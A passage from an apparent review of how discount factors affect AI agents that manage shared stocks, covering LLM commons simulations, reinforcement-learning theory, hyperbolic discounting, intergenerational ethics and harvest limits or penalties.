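Laws may have helped when fish were plentiful, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons. Laws made almost no difference when fish were scarce.

The agents often proposed expelling members but rarely agreed to it. Across the three lakes, they passed 35% of proposed catch limits but only 1.6% of proposals whose preview named someone to be expelled. At the smallest lake, removing one agent would bring the group's needs down to the 28 tons the lake can supply, yet 91 of the 118 expulsion proposals there would have removed at least two.

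The success rate in the 56-ton version rose from 2.5% to 27.5% when the models could reason at length before acting and the group started with a treasury of 100 units. The longer reasoning led the models to propose and pass more expulsions. All five members survived in 10 of the 11 successful runs with these changes.

These failures are weak evidence about discounting. An agent that will starve this month can't use next month's fish, so even a perfectly patient one may do best to overfish. A separate test is more suggestive, in which Rehm had the models vote on versions of one law. They approved it 8% of the time when it would expel a named agent immediately and 33% of the time when it would expel a named agent later. The difference looks like discounting of a delayed harm, but the ballots also presented the two expulsions differently.

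### A shared energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues looked for the point where language models start to deplete a stock. Four copies of a model each managed an electricity user with a surplus by day and a shortage at night. They shared a reserve that held up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and refilled by logistic growth. The researchers prompted each agent to keep its own power supply going and warned it that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone. The agents could not communicate, and they did not know that the run would end after 24 rounds.

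After using their own batteries, the four agents together needed 11 kWh per round from the reserve. The researchers changed only how fast the reserve grew. If growth fell short of demand, the agents could still protect the reserve by consuming less or contributing more of their daytime surplus.

The table shows how far, on average, the reserve fell below its most productive level, which is half of capacity. A score of 0 means it never fell below that level, and 1 means it was always empty. The last two rows give calculated results for self-interested users with a known discount factor.

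| | Peak growth 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Calculated, γ = 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| Calculated, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it grew fast enough to meet their demand and ran it down when it didn't. At the slowest growth rate, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs. The agents then had to rely on backup grid power, and more than 90% of that use came in the second half of the run.

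The models' results resemble those of self-interested users with a γ between about 0.90 and 0.92, whereas users with a γ of 0.94 or more would have preserved the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve refills or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern, and they do not claim to have measured a discount factor inside the models.

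Much of the pattern fits an even simpler explanation, that each agent always requests the 2.75 kWh it needs without considering the future. The reserve would then hold steady or grow if peak growth were at least 11 kWh, and run out if it were lower. With peak growth of 9.17 kWh, it would be empty in about ten rounds, ignoring wear. The runs that emptied it took 14 to 20 rounds on average, depending on the model, so the agents were more careful than this explanation assumes. But a habit of meeting present needs could still explain the level of peak growth below which depletion begins.

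More reasoning did not reliably improve scores. At the slowest growth rate, it reduced Gemini's score from 0.455 to 0.102 but did not significantly change GPT's or Grok's.

### Does a language model have a discount factor?

A Q-learner's programmer sets its discount factor, γ, and so knows how much it discounts rewards at each step. A prompted language model reads a description of the lake and states how much it will catch. It does not normally learn from its rewards during the simulation, and the procedure does not apply a fixed discount to next month's fish. Its developer may have used a discount factor in training, but that factor applied to steps in the training tasks, not to months in the simulation.

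Researchers can still ask which γ would best explain a model's choices, as in the energy study, but the answer may not carry over to another prompt. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the same model preserved the stock four times as long when the story was about fish as when it was about pollution, although the rules were the same.

Descriptions of the other agents also affect how sustainably a group fishes. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told groups of three GovSim agents that they had good or bad relations with one another. They tested four older models with three kinds of relation, such as trust. In 10 of the 12 combinations, groups with good relations clearly managed the lake more sustainably than groups with bad ones. The agents may have valued later catches equally in both cases and only expected the others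 to behave differently.

### What happens when the prompt states a discount factor?

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a donation game with nine agents, in which the prompt tells the models how much to discount future rewards. In each round, one agent can give up 1 unit so that another receives 5. The same two agents never meet twice, but the recipient posts a public message about the donor that future partners can read. An agent that refuses to give may therefore receive less later.

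In theory, such reputations can sustain cooperation if γ is at least the cost divided by the benefit, which is 0.2 here. The researchers told the agents that the game would continue indefinitely and that their discount factor was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99. The table shows how often they cooperated, averaged over five runs.

| Model | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 80% | 100% |
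| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Most of the models cooperated more at higher values. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini matched the theory most closely, with almost no cooperation below the threshold and a great deal above it. GPT-4o Mini cooperated almost every time, regardless of how the prompt described discounting.

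The effect of patience depended on the game's other rules, as the theory predicts. With γ = 0.99 but no public messages, none of the four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models ever cooperated. Even with messages, these models almost never cooperated when they knew the game would last exactly 36 rounds. A known ending removes the reason to protect a reputation, just as it does the reason to leave fish in the lake.

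This is only indirect evidence about harvesting, because the donation game has no stock. An agent cooperates to protect its reputation and does not need to predict how fast fish grow or how many the others will leave. The prompts also explained how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium, although cooperation at γ = 0.99 was broadly similar without that explanation. A model could do well in the donation game by recognizing a familiar problem from game theory and still misjudge a fishery.

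GovSim would allow a more direct test if the prompt stated a discount factor and did not reveal which month was last. A lone fisher told to use γ = 0.4 should empty the lake immediately, while one told to use 0.6 should leave 50 tons. If a model conserved the fish in both cases, its restraint would come from something other than the stated discount factor. If it emptied the lake in both, raising the stated discount factor would not protect the stock.

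## How should the discount rate be chosen for an agent that manages a stock?

An agent's discount rate should reflect what the owner gives up by waiting for a catch and the chance that the catch never comes. Programmers also lower the discount factor γ to make training easier, but easier training doesn't justify catching more fish now. The agent responds to γ in the same way whatever the reason for its value, so the programmer has to distinguish discounting that reflects the owner's interests from discounting that only helps training.

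### Which reasons justify running a stock down?

Tannira and Bettencourt trace discounting to three sources: impatience, the risk of being unable to collect a reward later, and a change in the standard by which people judge the reward, as when inflation reduces the value of a fixed sum. In machine learning, discounting is also used for convenience.

The owner's preference can justify depletion, as it does in Clark's model, at least if nobody else has a claim on the stock.

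A risk of losing the reward justifies a higher discount rate only if the fish themselves are at risk. Disease may destroy the stock for everyone, but if a manager loses a permit, the fish survive and somebody else can catch them. Suppose the manager of the earlier bay, where K is 1,000 tonnes and r is 0.2, has γ = 0.99 but a 10% chance of losing the permit each year. The manager should weight the next year by 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, which is a discount rate of about 12%. The manager's best stock then falls from 475 tonnes to 194. A government that will own the bay whoever holds the permit should not train its agent at that rate. A programmer also should not base the discount rate on the chance that a simulation stops, because the real fish remain after an episode ends.

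Easier learning does not justify depletion. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) distinguish two uses of the discount factor γ in *AdaGamma*. If the goal is a discounted return, γ is part of the objective. If the goal is a long-run total, a γ below 1 is a compromise that makes the agent's estimates less noisy but biased. In a fishery, this bias pushes the agent towards keeping a smaller stock.

### Maximizing the long-run average

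One alternative is to drop discounting and maximize the average reward per step over an endless run. Under this objective, a policy that wipes out the stock scores zero, and the best stock level to hold is the one that gives the highest yearly profit.

A long-run average is not affected by anything that happens only once. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, call the measure "often too asymptotic". The table compares two ways to manage the bay, starting from 550 tonnes. One takes 50 tonnes every year. The other takes 540 tonnes at once, then closes the fishery until the stock has recovered.

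| | Steady catch | Crash and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 50 | 540 |
| Each of years 1 to 24 | 50 | 0 |
| Year 25 | 50 | 22 |
| Every later year | 50 | 50 |
| Total for years 0 to 25 | 1,300 | 562 |
| Long-run average | 50 | 50 |

The crash results in a loss of 738 tonnes and 24 years without fishing, but both policies have the same average, so an agent that maximizes only the average has no incentive to avoid the crash.

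A second measure, bias, breaks the tie. It adds up how far a policy's rewards exceed or fall short of its long-run average. The steady catch has a bias of zero, and the crash has a bias of −738.

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best one for every γ above some threshold below 1. Crashing the stock is not Blackwell optimal, because the steady catch is worth more at any γ above about 0.92, even though the crash is worth more at γ = 0.9.

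Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, restate the classical result that when there are finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1 and also maximizes the long-run average reward. The result does not carry over directly to a risk-averse agent. Discounting makes later rewards smaller, and the agent is less cautious when less is at stake, so its best plan may call for different harvests at the same stock size in different years.

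### How close to 1 does γ have to be?

Suppose the bay's manager must leave a whole number of tonnes. A stock of 500 tonnes grows by only 0.0002 tonnes a year more than a stock of 499, so leaving the 500th tonne is worthwhile only if the discount rate is below 0.02%, which means a γ above about 0.9998. If the manager chooses in steps of ten tonnes, a γ of 0.998 is enough. If the manager can leave any amount, there is no threshold, because the best stock keeps rising slightly as γ approaches 1.

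This precision matters little in practice, because at γ = 0.99 the best stock is 475 tonnes, which yields 49.9 tonnes a year instead of 50. An owner who wants nearly the highest sustained catch can use an ordinary high γ, provided it suits the length of a time step.

Other problems need a much longer horizon. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) study turn-based games between two players with opposed interests, a class that includes decisions by a single agent. They cite examples with random transitions where the effective horizon needed, 1/(1 − γ), grows like 2 to the power n/3, with n the number of states. With 60 states, that is about a million steps. Their bounds are tighter than earlier ones because they compare only policies that differ in a single state.

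Finding a discounted policy also takes more computation as the effective horizon grows, so a threshold near 1 can make this approach very slow. Whether a polynomial-time method exists for Blackwell-optimal play in these games is still an open question. For games without randomness, *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) gives methods with a weaker guarantee, which is that they take polynomial time on average after small random changes to the input.

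An agent that has to learn from data may also be unable to establish which policy is better. In Boone and Tuynman's example, one policy earns 2 per step in the long run plus a single bonus, and the other earns 2 + θ per step without the bonus. The policy with the bonus is better if θ is zero, but the other eventually earns more if θ is even slightly positive, and no amount of data can prove that θ is exactly zero.

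Their algorithm treats near ties as ties and narrows the margin as data accumulate, so its chance of choosing the wrong policy shrinks to zero. It can certify its choice in finite time only if exactly one policy satisfies the optimality equations for both average reward and bias. I would be wary of applying it to a live fishery.

The method tries actions at random and assumes that the agent can always return to any earlier state. This assumption is false for a stock that can die out, but the method suits a simulator that can restock the bay.

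Discounting can also be used deliberately to favour faster solutions. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems and discounted the reward for a correct answer by the length of the reasoning. They prove that when γ is close enough to 1, the best policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest successful reasoning. A lower γ can favour speed over accuracy. For example, a method that always succeeds but takes one extra step beats a method that succeeds 90% of the time only if γ is above 0.9. In their experiments, answers became much shorter with no loss of accuracy. A fishery manager could likewise use γ to choose the quicker of two recoveries, provided γ is high enough not to favour depletion.

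### What a high γ costs

A higher γ slows learning and magnifies errors. If an agent misjudges the sustainable catch by 1 tonne a year, its estimate of the stock's value is off by 1/(1 − γ) tonnes. Learning slows by a similar factor. In the earlier Q-learning example, where the agent holds the bay at its most productive size, each update closes a fraction α(1 − γ) of the gap between the estimate and its final value. The table uses a learning rate, α, of 0.1.

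| Discount factor γ | Value error from misjudging the catch by 1 tonne a year | Updates needed to close 95% of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 tonnes | About 300 |
| 0.99 | 100 tonnes | About 3,000 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 tonnes | About 30,000 |

The growth can be even faster for some methods that learn without a model. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, the data these methods need grow with the cube of the effective horizon, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 would multiply the requirement by a thousand.

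A high γ can also hide the effect of a single choice. *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that search for promising solar-cell materials. With γ = 0.99, all three algorithms tested earned about as much reward as a random policy, even though their value estimates fitted the training targets well. They performed better at a lower γ. The paper estimates that the part of the learning signal that depends on the agent's choice is approximately proportional to 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.99 it is a hundredth of its size at γ = 0. Other details of the algorithms also affect performance, and choices in this task have few lasting consequences. In a fishery, where choices have many lasting consequences, lowering γ would discard information that the agent needs.

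For a stock, the bias from a low discount factor γ is more serious than the noise from a high one, because the bias always favours a smaller stock and more training does not remove it. The noise can push the harvest either way, and more simulated experience reduces it. If a programmer needs a low γ in training, the programmer should still test the finished policy at the owner's γ.

### Learners with several horizons

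Some recent agents adjust their own horizon. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* found that the best effective horizon was 16 to 32 steps for gathering scattered items in a simulated grid, but about 128 steps when a distant prize would disappear after a time limit. Its learner keeps separate value estimates for several discount factors, and a small network weights them according to the current state. This network trains without discounting, so the shorter horizons help the agent learn but are not its final goal.

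When the researchers switched the agent between three tasks, it kept earning 36 to 40 points out of a possible 40. In five of the runs, however, the agent gave more weight in the third task to discount factors that performed poorly on their own. The items did not grow back, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether such an agent would conserve a stock.

*AdaGamma* instead learns a single γ for each state, between 0.9 and 0.999. An agent that picks γ to reduce its own prediction error can do so simply by lowering γ, because a lower γ leaves less of the future to predict. In three test environments, one version trained this way settled at an average γ of 0.9, the lowest value allowed. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by making the agent match rewards summed over several steps, using a separate reference discount.

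Their method improved performance on simulated control tasks and in a four-week trial at the delivery company JD Logistics. But it tends to choose a lower γ where the next state predicts later rewards poorly. If a nearly collapsed fish stock behaves erratically, the agent could discount future rewards more heavily when the fish most need protection.

### Discount rates that fall with delay

People and animals often discount at a higher rate over short delays than over long ones, a pattern psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. Tannira and Bettencourt show that uncertainty about the right rate is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9% a year. The effective rate starts at the average, 5%. After 50 years, a reward keeps about 61% of its weight at the low rate and 1% at the high rate, so almost all the remaining weight comes from the low rate, and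 the effective rate at that delay is about 1.1%.

A discount rate that falls over time gives distant catches more weight, but it can still lead to depletion. Duncan, Hepburn and Papachristodoulou (2011), in *Optimal harvesting of fish stocks under a time-varying discount rate*, found that the best plan runs the stock down early, while the rate is high, and lets it recover later. If the planner keeps restarting the calculation, the recovery may never come, and the stock can fall to a level where the best policy is to harvest it to extinction.

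Suppose the bay's manager values a catch next year at 80% of one now, but discounts by only about 1% for each year after that. With 550 tonnes in the water, the best plan is to catch 272 now, close the fishery for the next four years, and then hold the stock at about 475. A year later, the remaining 278 tonnes have grown to 318. The closure is due to begin, but the manager again values a catch next year at only 80% of one now, so the best new plan is to catch 40 tonnes and delay the closure by a year. A manager who makes a new plan every year therefore keeps the stock at 278 tonnes and never closes the fishery. A constant γ avoids this because the relative weight of two future years stays the same as they approach.

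Logistic growth keeps the bay's stock from collapsing, but a species that cannot recover from low numbers lacks this protection. Hepburn shows in *Hyperbolic discounting and resource collapse* that a planner may unintentionally wipe out a stock near its minimum viable size by repeatedly postponing a planned cut in consumption. Both papers connect their results with the collapse of the Peruvian anchovy fishery. Competition between boats can also delay such cuts, so the resemblance is weak evidence that discounting was to blame.

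Strulik (2017), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Time-Consistent Solution of Three Canonical Environmental Problems*, offers a way out: let the rate fall with the calendar date and not with the delay from the moment of planning. The rate in year t is

ρ(t) = ab/(1 + at),

where a is positive and b is greater than 1. With a = 0.05 and b = 2, it starts at 10%, reaches 5% after 20 years and 2% after 80. Planners in different years apply the same rate to any given future year, so they have no reason to abandon each other's plans. The rate approaches zero, and the stock approaches its most productive size. Strulik calculates that this schedule gives a constant income the same present value as a fixed rate of 5% would, yet a fixed 5% would eventually exhaust a stock with an intrinsic growth rate of 5%.

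Strulik's model uses logistic growth, so even a tiny stock can recover. If the resource had a minimum viable population, the high early discount rates could still drive it to extinction. Later planners would also have to accept a much lower discount rate for their own near future than today's planners use for theirs.

### When each generation decides for itself

Ekeland, Karp and Sumaila (2011), in *Equilibrium management of fisheries with altruistic overlapping generations*, assume that no decision-maker can bind their successors. People discount their own future welfare at one rate and the welfare of the unborn at another, and the combined rate usually changes with delay. The researchers therefore model successive decision-makers as players in a game, each of whom controls only the harvest in their own period. The outcome is a Markov perfect equilibrium, as in the fish war.

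If people care about the unborn even a little, the equilibrium stock equals that of a sole owner whose discount rate is people's own rate of impatience minus the population's growth rate. Caring more doesn't change the stock. If people don't care about the unborn at all, the sole owner's discount rate is instead people's rate of impatience plus their yearly chance of death.

With impatience of 2%, a death rate of 1.3% and a constant population, these rates are 2% and 3.3%. In the earlier fishery with r = 0.05 and a cost of 10/x per fish, the stock is 40 fish if people have some concern for the unborn, however great, and about 32 if they have none.

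This is because the next players would catch any extra fish almost at once. Only the discount rate over the shortest delay then affects the decision, and that rate is the same for every positive level of concern. Ekeland, Sumaila and Pareja (2011), in *Sustainable fisheries management*, reach a matching result for a constant population. They express it as lowering the present generation's rate by the rate at which the population renews itself. Both results require profit to be proportional to the catch. They suggest that concern for future people gives a stock only limited protection unless something also restrains the people who come next.

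### Should future people's welfare count for less?

*Intergenerational Equity with Individual Impatience in an OLG Model* (Endress, Pongkijvorasin and colleagues, 2013) reviews the dispute over discounting future welfare. Opponents argue that people's welfare should not count for less because they are born later. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible" in 1928. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the welfare of someone fishing a century from now counts about 14% as much as the same welfare today. With equal weights, no harvesting costs and no better investment available, a planner would keep the stock at its most productive size.

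The economists Kenneth Arrow and Partha Dasgupta reply that giving all generations equal weight can demand too much of people alive now. In a standard growth model, the first generation might have to save two-thirds of its income or more. Similarly, a fish stock at 5% of its carrying capacity, with r = 0.05, needs about 59 years without fishing to reach its most productive size, so today's fishers might give up their livelihood for catches they will never see. Endress and colleagues answer that a planner can limit the sacrifice by giving more weight to equality between generations. In a fishery, that could mean allowing some fishing during a slower recovery.

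Another defence of discounting is that a planner should respect people's own impatience. Endress and colleagues let each person be impatient within their own lifetime while the planner weights all generations equally. Total consumption over time then depends on how the planner weights generations, not on personal impatience. A fisher's wish to consume sooner therefore doesn't justify leaving less to later generations.

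The argument from investment returns, which they associate with William Nordhaus, is harder to dismiss. Take the earlier stock with K = 100, r = 0.05 and no harvesting costs. Cutting it from 50 fish to 25 provides 25 fish now and reduces every later year's catch by about 0.31 fish. If the owner invests the proceeds at 5%, the annual return is worth 1.25 fish, four times the loss. Even someone who weights all generations equally could then favour the smaller stock. But the money has to reach the people who lose the fish and be an adequate substitute. If the owner spends it, later generations have fewer fish and no compensation.

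Economists also discount because they expect future people to be richer, so an extra dollar will add less to their welfare. In a common formula, the growth rate of consumption is multiplied by a measure of how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises, and the result is added to the rate of impatience. With 1% impatience, 2% growth and a multiplier of 2, the discount rate is 5%, compared with 1% if there is no growth.

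Lampert (2019), in *Over-exploitation of natural resources is followed by inevitable declines in economic growth*, points out that harvesting on a global scale affects economic growth. Overharvesting keeps growth and the discount rate high for a while, but both fall once the degraded resources can no longer support the catch. The manager of one small fishery can reasonably take the economy's growth as given, but a planner for the world's fisheries who assumes that today's growth will continue undervalues the fish left for later.

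## Can limits on harvesting succeed where a lower discount rate fails?

A limit on harvesting can protect a stock where a lower discount rate does not, either because even an agent that does not discount would do best to risk a collapse or because rivals would catch whatever a patient agent leaves. The limit works only if it suits the actual size of the stock and is enforced.

### When a patient agent still risks a collapse

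Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018) examined the first case with a two-state model in *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*. In the good state, an agent can act cautiously, which earns R_l in every step and keeps the environment good, or it can take a risk. The risky action earns a larger reward, R_h, with probability 1 − δ, but with probability δ the environment collapses and the agent earns nothing. A degraded environment yields no reward and recovers with probability q in each step if the agent puts little pressure on it.

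Let V be the value of the risky policy in the good state and D its value in the degraded state. Scale both so that a constant reward of R is worth R. Then

D = γ[qV + (1 − q)D],

V = (1 − δ)[(1 − γ)R_h + γV] + δγD.

The first equation gives D = γqV/(1 − γ + γq). Substituting this into the second gives

V = (1 − δ)R_h / [1 + γδ/(1 − γ + γq)],

which is a rearrangement of the formula in the paper's methods section. The numerator is the expected reward from one risky step, and the denominator accounts for the time lost to collapses. Caution is worth R_l, so the agent does best to take the risk when V is larger than R_l.

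The table shows the highest chance of collapse at which the risk is worth taking if the cautious reward is half the risky one.

| Chance of recovery per step, q | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 19% | 15% | 14% |
| 2% | 50% | 10% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| Never recovers | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0% |

Suppose that q is 20% and the chance of collapse is 10%. An agent with γ = 1 takes the risk because it earns an average of 0.6R_h per step that way, compared with 0.5R_h from caution. It does so even though it spends a third of its time in the degraded state, averaging ten steps in the good state and then five in the degraded one. Its discount rate is already zero, so making it more patient cannot change its choice. A perfectly patient agent avoids every risk of collapse only if collapse is permanent.

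### Optimal, sustainable and safe

Barfuss and colleagues judge a policy by three standards. It is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. It is sustainable if every state that the agent eventually visits has at least a minimum acceptable value, R_min. It is safe if the agent eventually visits only the good state.

The risky policy is never safe, but it can count as sustainable. With the same numbers and R_min at 0.3R_h, the degraded state is worth about 0.14R_h at γ = 0.5, which is below the minimum, and 0.44R_h at γ = 0.9, which is above it. A collapse is acceptable to the more patient agent because it gives more weight to the recovery, but it might not be acceptable to people who earn nothing in the meantime. The cautious policy is always safe, but it is unsustainable if R_l is below R_min, as when a catch limit leaves fishers with too little income to live on.

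When the researchers varied all five parameters evenly between 0 and 1, the three standards agreed in about 45% of the parameter space. That figure includes policies that failed all three, the most common result. The most common disagreement was a risky policy that was optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. The 45% is not an estimate of how often the standards agree in practice, because real collapse probabilities are not spread evenly over that range.

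For fisheries, the paper assumes that collapse comes after about 20 years and recovery takes about 50. If the cautious policy again earns half as much as the risky one, the risky policy is optimal at discount rates above about 3.3% a year. That threshold is well within the range economists use, and the paper reaches no clear conclusion about fisheries.

Barfuss and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, choosing the most valuable policy among those that are safe and sustainable. In their model, this forbids the risky action in the good state, so the discount factor no longer affects the choice.

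### Limits on the stock and the catch

In the earlier bay, where K is 1,000 tonnes and r is 0.2, an agent with γ = 0.8 does best to catch everything. If it must leave at least 400 tonnes, it takes whatever is above 400 and then catches the growth of 48 tonnes each year after that. The floor does not affect an owner with γ = 0.99, who would keep 475 tonnes anyway. A floor can protect a stock that the harvester would rather clear, unlike a safe standard of conservation, which marks where a harvester conserves by choice.

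A programmer can enforce the floor by having software correct the agent's actions before they take effect. A model predicts which actions would meet the requirement, and the software moves the agent's choice into that set. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a study of heating and cooling systems, calls this projection. In the bay, the software would reduce any request that would leave less than 400 tonnes.

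How well the limit protects the stock depends on how accurate the stock estimate is. The table shows what happens if surveys always overestimate the stock by 20% and an impatient fleet fishes all year, taking as much as the limit allows.

| Limit | Stock with accurate surveys | Stock with surveys 20% too high |
|---|---|---|
| No fishing below 400 tonnes | 400 tonnes | 333 tonnes |
| At most 10% of the stock a year | 500 tonnes | 400 tonnes |
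| At most the maximum sustainable yield | 500 tonnes | 0 after about 26 years |

The first two limits tighten as the stock shrinks, so the survey error leaves a smaller stock but does not destroy it. The third is a fixed quota, set at the estimated maximum sustainable yield. Surveys that read 20% too high put the carrying capacity at 1,200 tonnes and the quota at 60 tonnes a year instead of 50. The stock can never grow by 60 tonnes a year, so harvesting the full quota shrinks it to nothing.

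Rawat's simulated fishery capped each catch at 50% above the maximum sustainable yield, but a harvester that ignored the future still emptied it in about 15 steps. A constant catch of half the maximum sustainable yield did not cause a collapse.

The harvesting rule can also be simple when the quota varies with the stock. *Resource Extraction from a Stochastic Population with Harvesting Quotas* proves that, under general conditions, the policy with the highest long-run average under such a quota still depends on a single threshold stock.

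### A penalty as a price on the stock

Another approach is to let the agent exceed the limit but penalize it for doing so. Economists call the value of leaving one more fish in the water its shadow price. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) prove in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* that a sole owner who does not discount should fish at full effort if the market price is at least the shadow price, and not at all otherwise. An impatient agent sets the shadow price too low, and a penalty can make up the difference.

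Suppose the agent pays λ for each tonne by which the stock it leaves falls short of 400. Catching one more tonne below that level earns 1 now, but costs the penalty and a future catch worth γ(1 + F′(s)), where s is the stock left. The agent therefore respects the floor if

λ ≥ 1 − γ(1 + F′(400)) = 1 − 1.04γ.

The table shows the result of smaller penalties at γ = 0.8.

| Penalty per tonne of shortfall | Stock the agent leaves |
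|---|---|
| 0.04 or less | 0 tonnes |
| 0.05 | 31 tonnes |
| 0.10 | 188 tonnes |
| 0.15 | 344 tonnes |
| 0.168 or more | 400 tonnes |

At γ = 0.5, the agent needs a penalty of at least 0.48 to respect the floor. With a penalty of 0.168, it still clears the bay. A fixed penalty therefore works only if the programmer knows how impatient the agent is. Shortening the time step without changing γ could make an adequate penalty too small.

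A penalty that rises with the square of the shortfall is almost zero for the first tonne below the floor, so this agent always leaves the stock slightly below the floor. *CSPO* (2026) explains that smooth penalties of this kind usually match the original limit exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity. But large coefficients can make training noisier and the agent too cautious.

### Letting the agent learn the price

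Programmers can instead state the limit and let training find the penalty. In the standard method, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, training seeks

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of J − λ(J_C − d).

J is the expected discounted reward, J_C is the expected discounted total of violations, and d is the amount allowed. The multiplier λ tends to rise when violations exceed d and fall when they are below it. In the bay, with no shortfall allowed and γ = 0.8, λ would have to reach about 0.168.

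*Position* (2025) argues for this approach over fixed penalties in deep learning generally. In one of its experiments, a model trained to meet a stated limit reached 84% accuracy, while the fixed penalty that came closest to the limit gave 74%. It also proves that in some problems no fixed penalty coefficient leads to the best solution within the limit.

A stock that breeds slowly when scarce can cause this problem. In the earlier example, proportional growth peaks at 45 fish. If the agent earns a fixed credit for each fish it leaves, its best long-run stock jumps from zero to about 45 as the credit rises. No size of credit will make the agent hold the stock at 20, even though doing so may be the most profitable plan for an impatient owner who must leave at least 20.

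Bista warns that an agent trained with a learned penalty λ breaks the harvest limit if λ reacts too slowly, and becomes too cautious if λ reacts too strongly. Breaking the limit during training could destroy a real stock.

A more serious problem is that J_C discounts future violations, just as the agent's objective discounts future rewards. Suppose each year below the floor counts as one violation, the limit d is 1 and γ is 0.9. A collapse that begins in year 22 and lasts forever adds up to only 0.98 violations, so it satisfies the constraint that the programmer added to protect the distant future.

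A limit on the average stock can also allow a collapse. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* points out that a single multiplier constrains the average violation, not the violation at each step. If the stock must average at least 400 tonnes over 20 years, an agent can hold it at 450 tonnes for 18 years and leave the bay empty for the last two. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a separate multiplier for each state, so that compliance in other states cannot offset a violation.

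### Fees or quotas for real fleets

A fee on landed fish makes fishers pay for reducing the stock. In the earlier fishery, a fish sells for 1 and costs 10/x to catch when the stock is x. With a fee of 0.80 per fish, fishing stops being profitable when the stock falls to 50, however impatient the fleet is. The regulator does not need to know the current stock, because the fishers find out how hard the fish are to catch. This does not correct a quota based on a bad survey.

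Hannesson and Kennedy (2005) found in simulations that uncertainty about fish growth, combined with imprecise stock estimates, favours fees over quotas. Quotas can be better when the price or the availability of fish is uncertain. If the price in the example rises from 1 to 1.20, the same fee protects 25 fish instead of 50. If fish cost nothing to catch, a constant fee below the price does not protect the stock, because it reduces the profit on present and future catches in the same proportion.

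Fees may also have an advantage when the regulator cannot tell how many fishers are breaking the rules. *Prices versus Quantities* reports a 2008 result to this effect. It also shows that the economist Martin Weitzman's general case for fees, made in 2002, does not apply to every kind of fishery.

### Rewarding the agent for staying within limits

Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019) removed the reward for extraction in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*. They trained agents with γ = 0.96 to manage two simplified models of the world's economy and climate. In one version, an agent earned a reward of 1 for each step in which atmospheric carbon stayed below a ceiling and living standards stayed above a minimum, and 0 otherwise.

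An agent with this reward gains nothing by using up a resource sooner, so even an impatient one has no reason to cross a boundary, but it also has no reason to stay far from one. Some agents reached a state that remained within the limits without further management. Others settled close to the boundary in an economy without renewable energy, where they had to keep intervening forever. When the reward was the distance from the boundaries, trained agents always headed for the secure state.

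A fishery manager with the first kind of reward might hold the stock so close to its floor that one bad winter would push it below. The second kind would encourage a larger stock, but it could lead the manager to stop fishing unless the limits included a minimum catch.

Discounting can still slow the learning. In the more complex model, agents first learned to do nothing between years 20 and 60, which led them to cross the carbon boundary after year 100. They needed many more training runs to learn to act early. With yearly steps and a discount factor of γ = 0.96, rewards after year 100 have less than 2% of the total weight.

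Errors in measurements reduced the agents' success more than missing measurements did. Agents that saw only population, capital and knowledge of renewable energy eventually did about as well as agents that saw everything, but random errors sharply reduced success in the more complex model. This suggests that, for a harvested stock, rewarding agents for staying inside the limits does not remove the need for accurate surveys.

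### Taking turns

With several harvesters, a limit also has to divide the catch among them. Danassis and colleagues found that agents can sometimes do this without anyone setting a quota. They trained up to 64 agents in a simulated fishery with PPO and γ = 0.99. The agents could not see the stock or each other, only their own last effort and reward and a number that cycled through a fixed sequence, like the days of the week.

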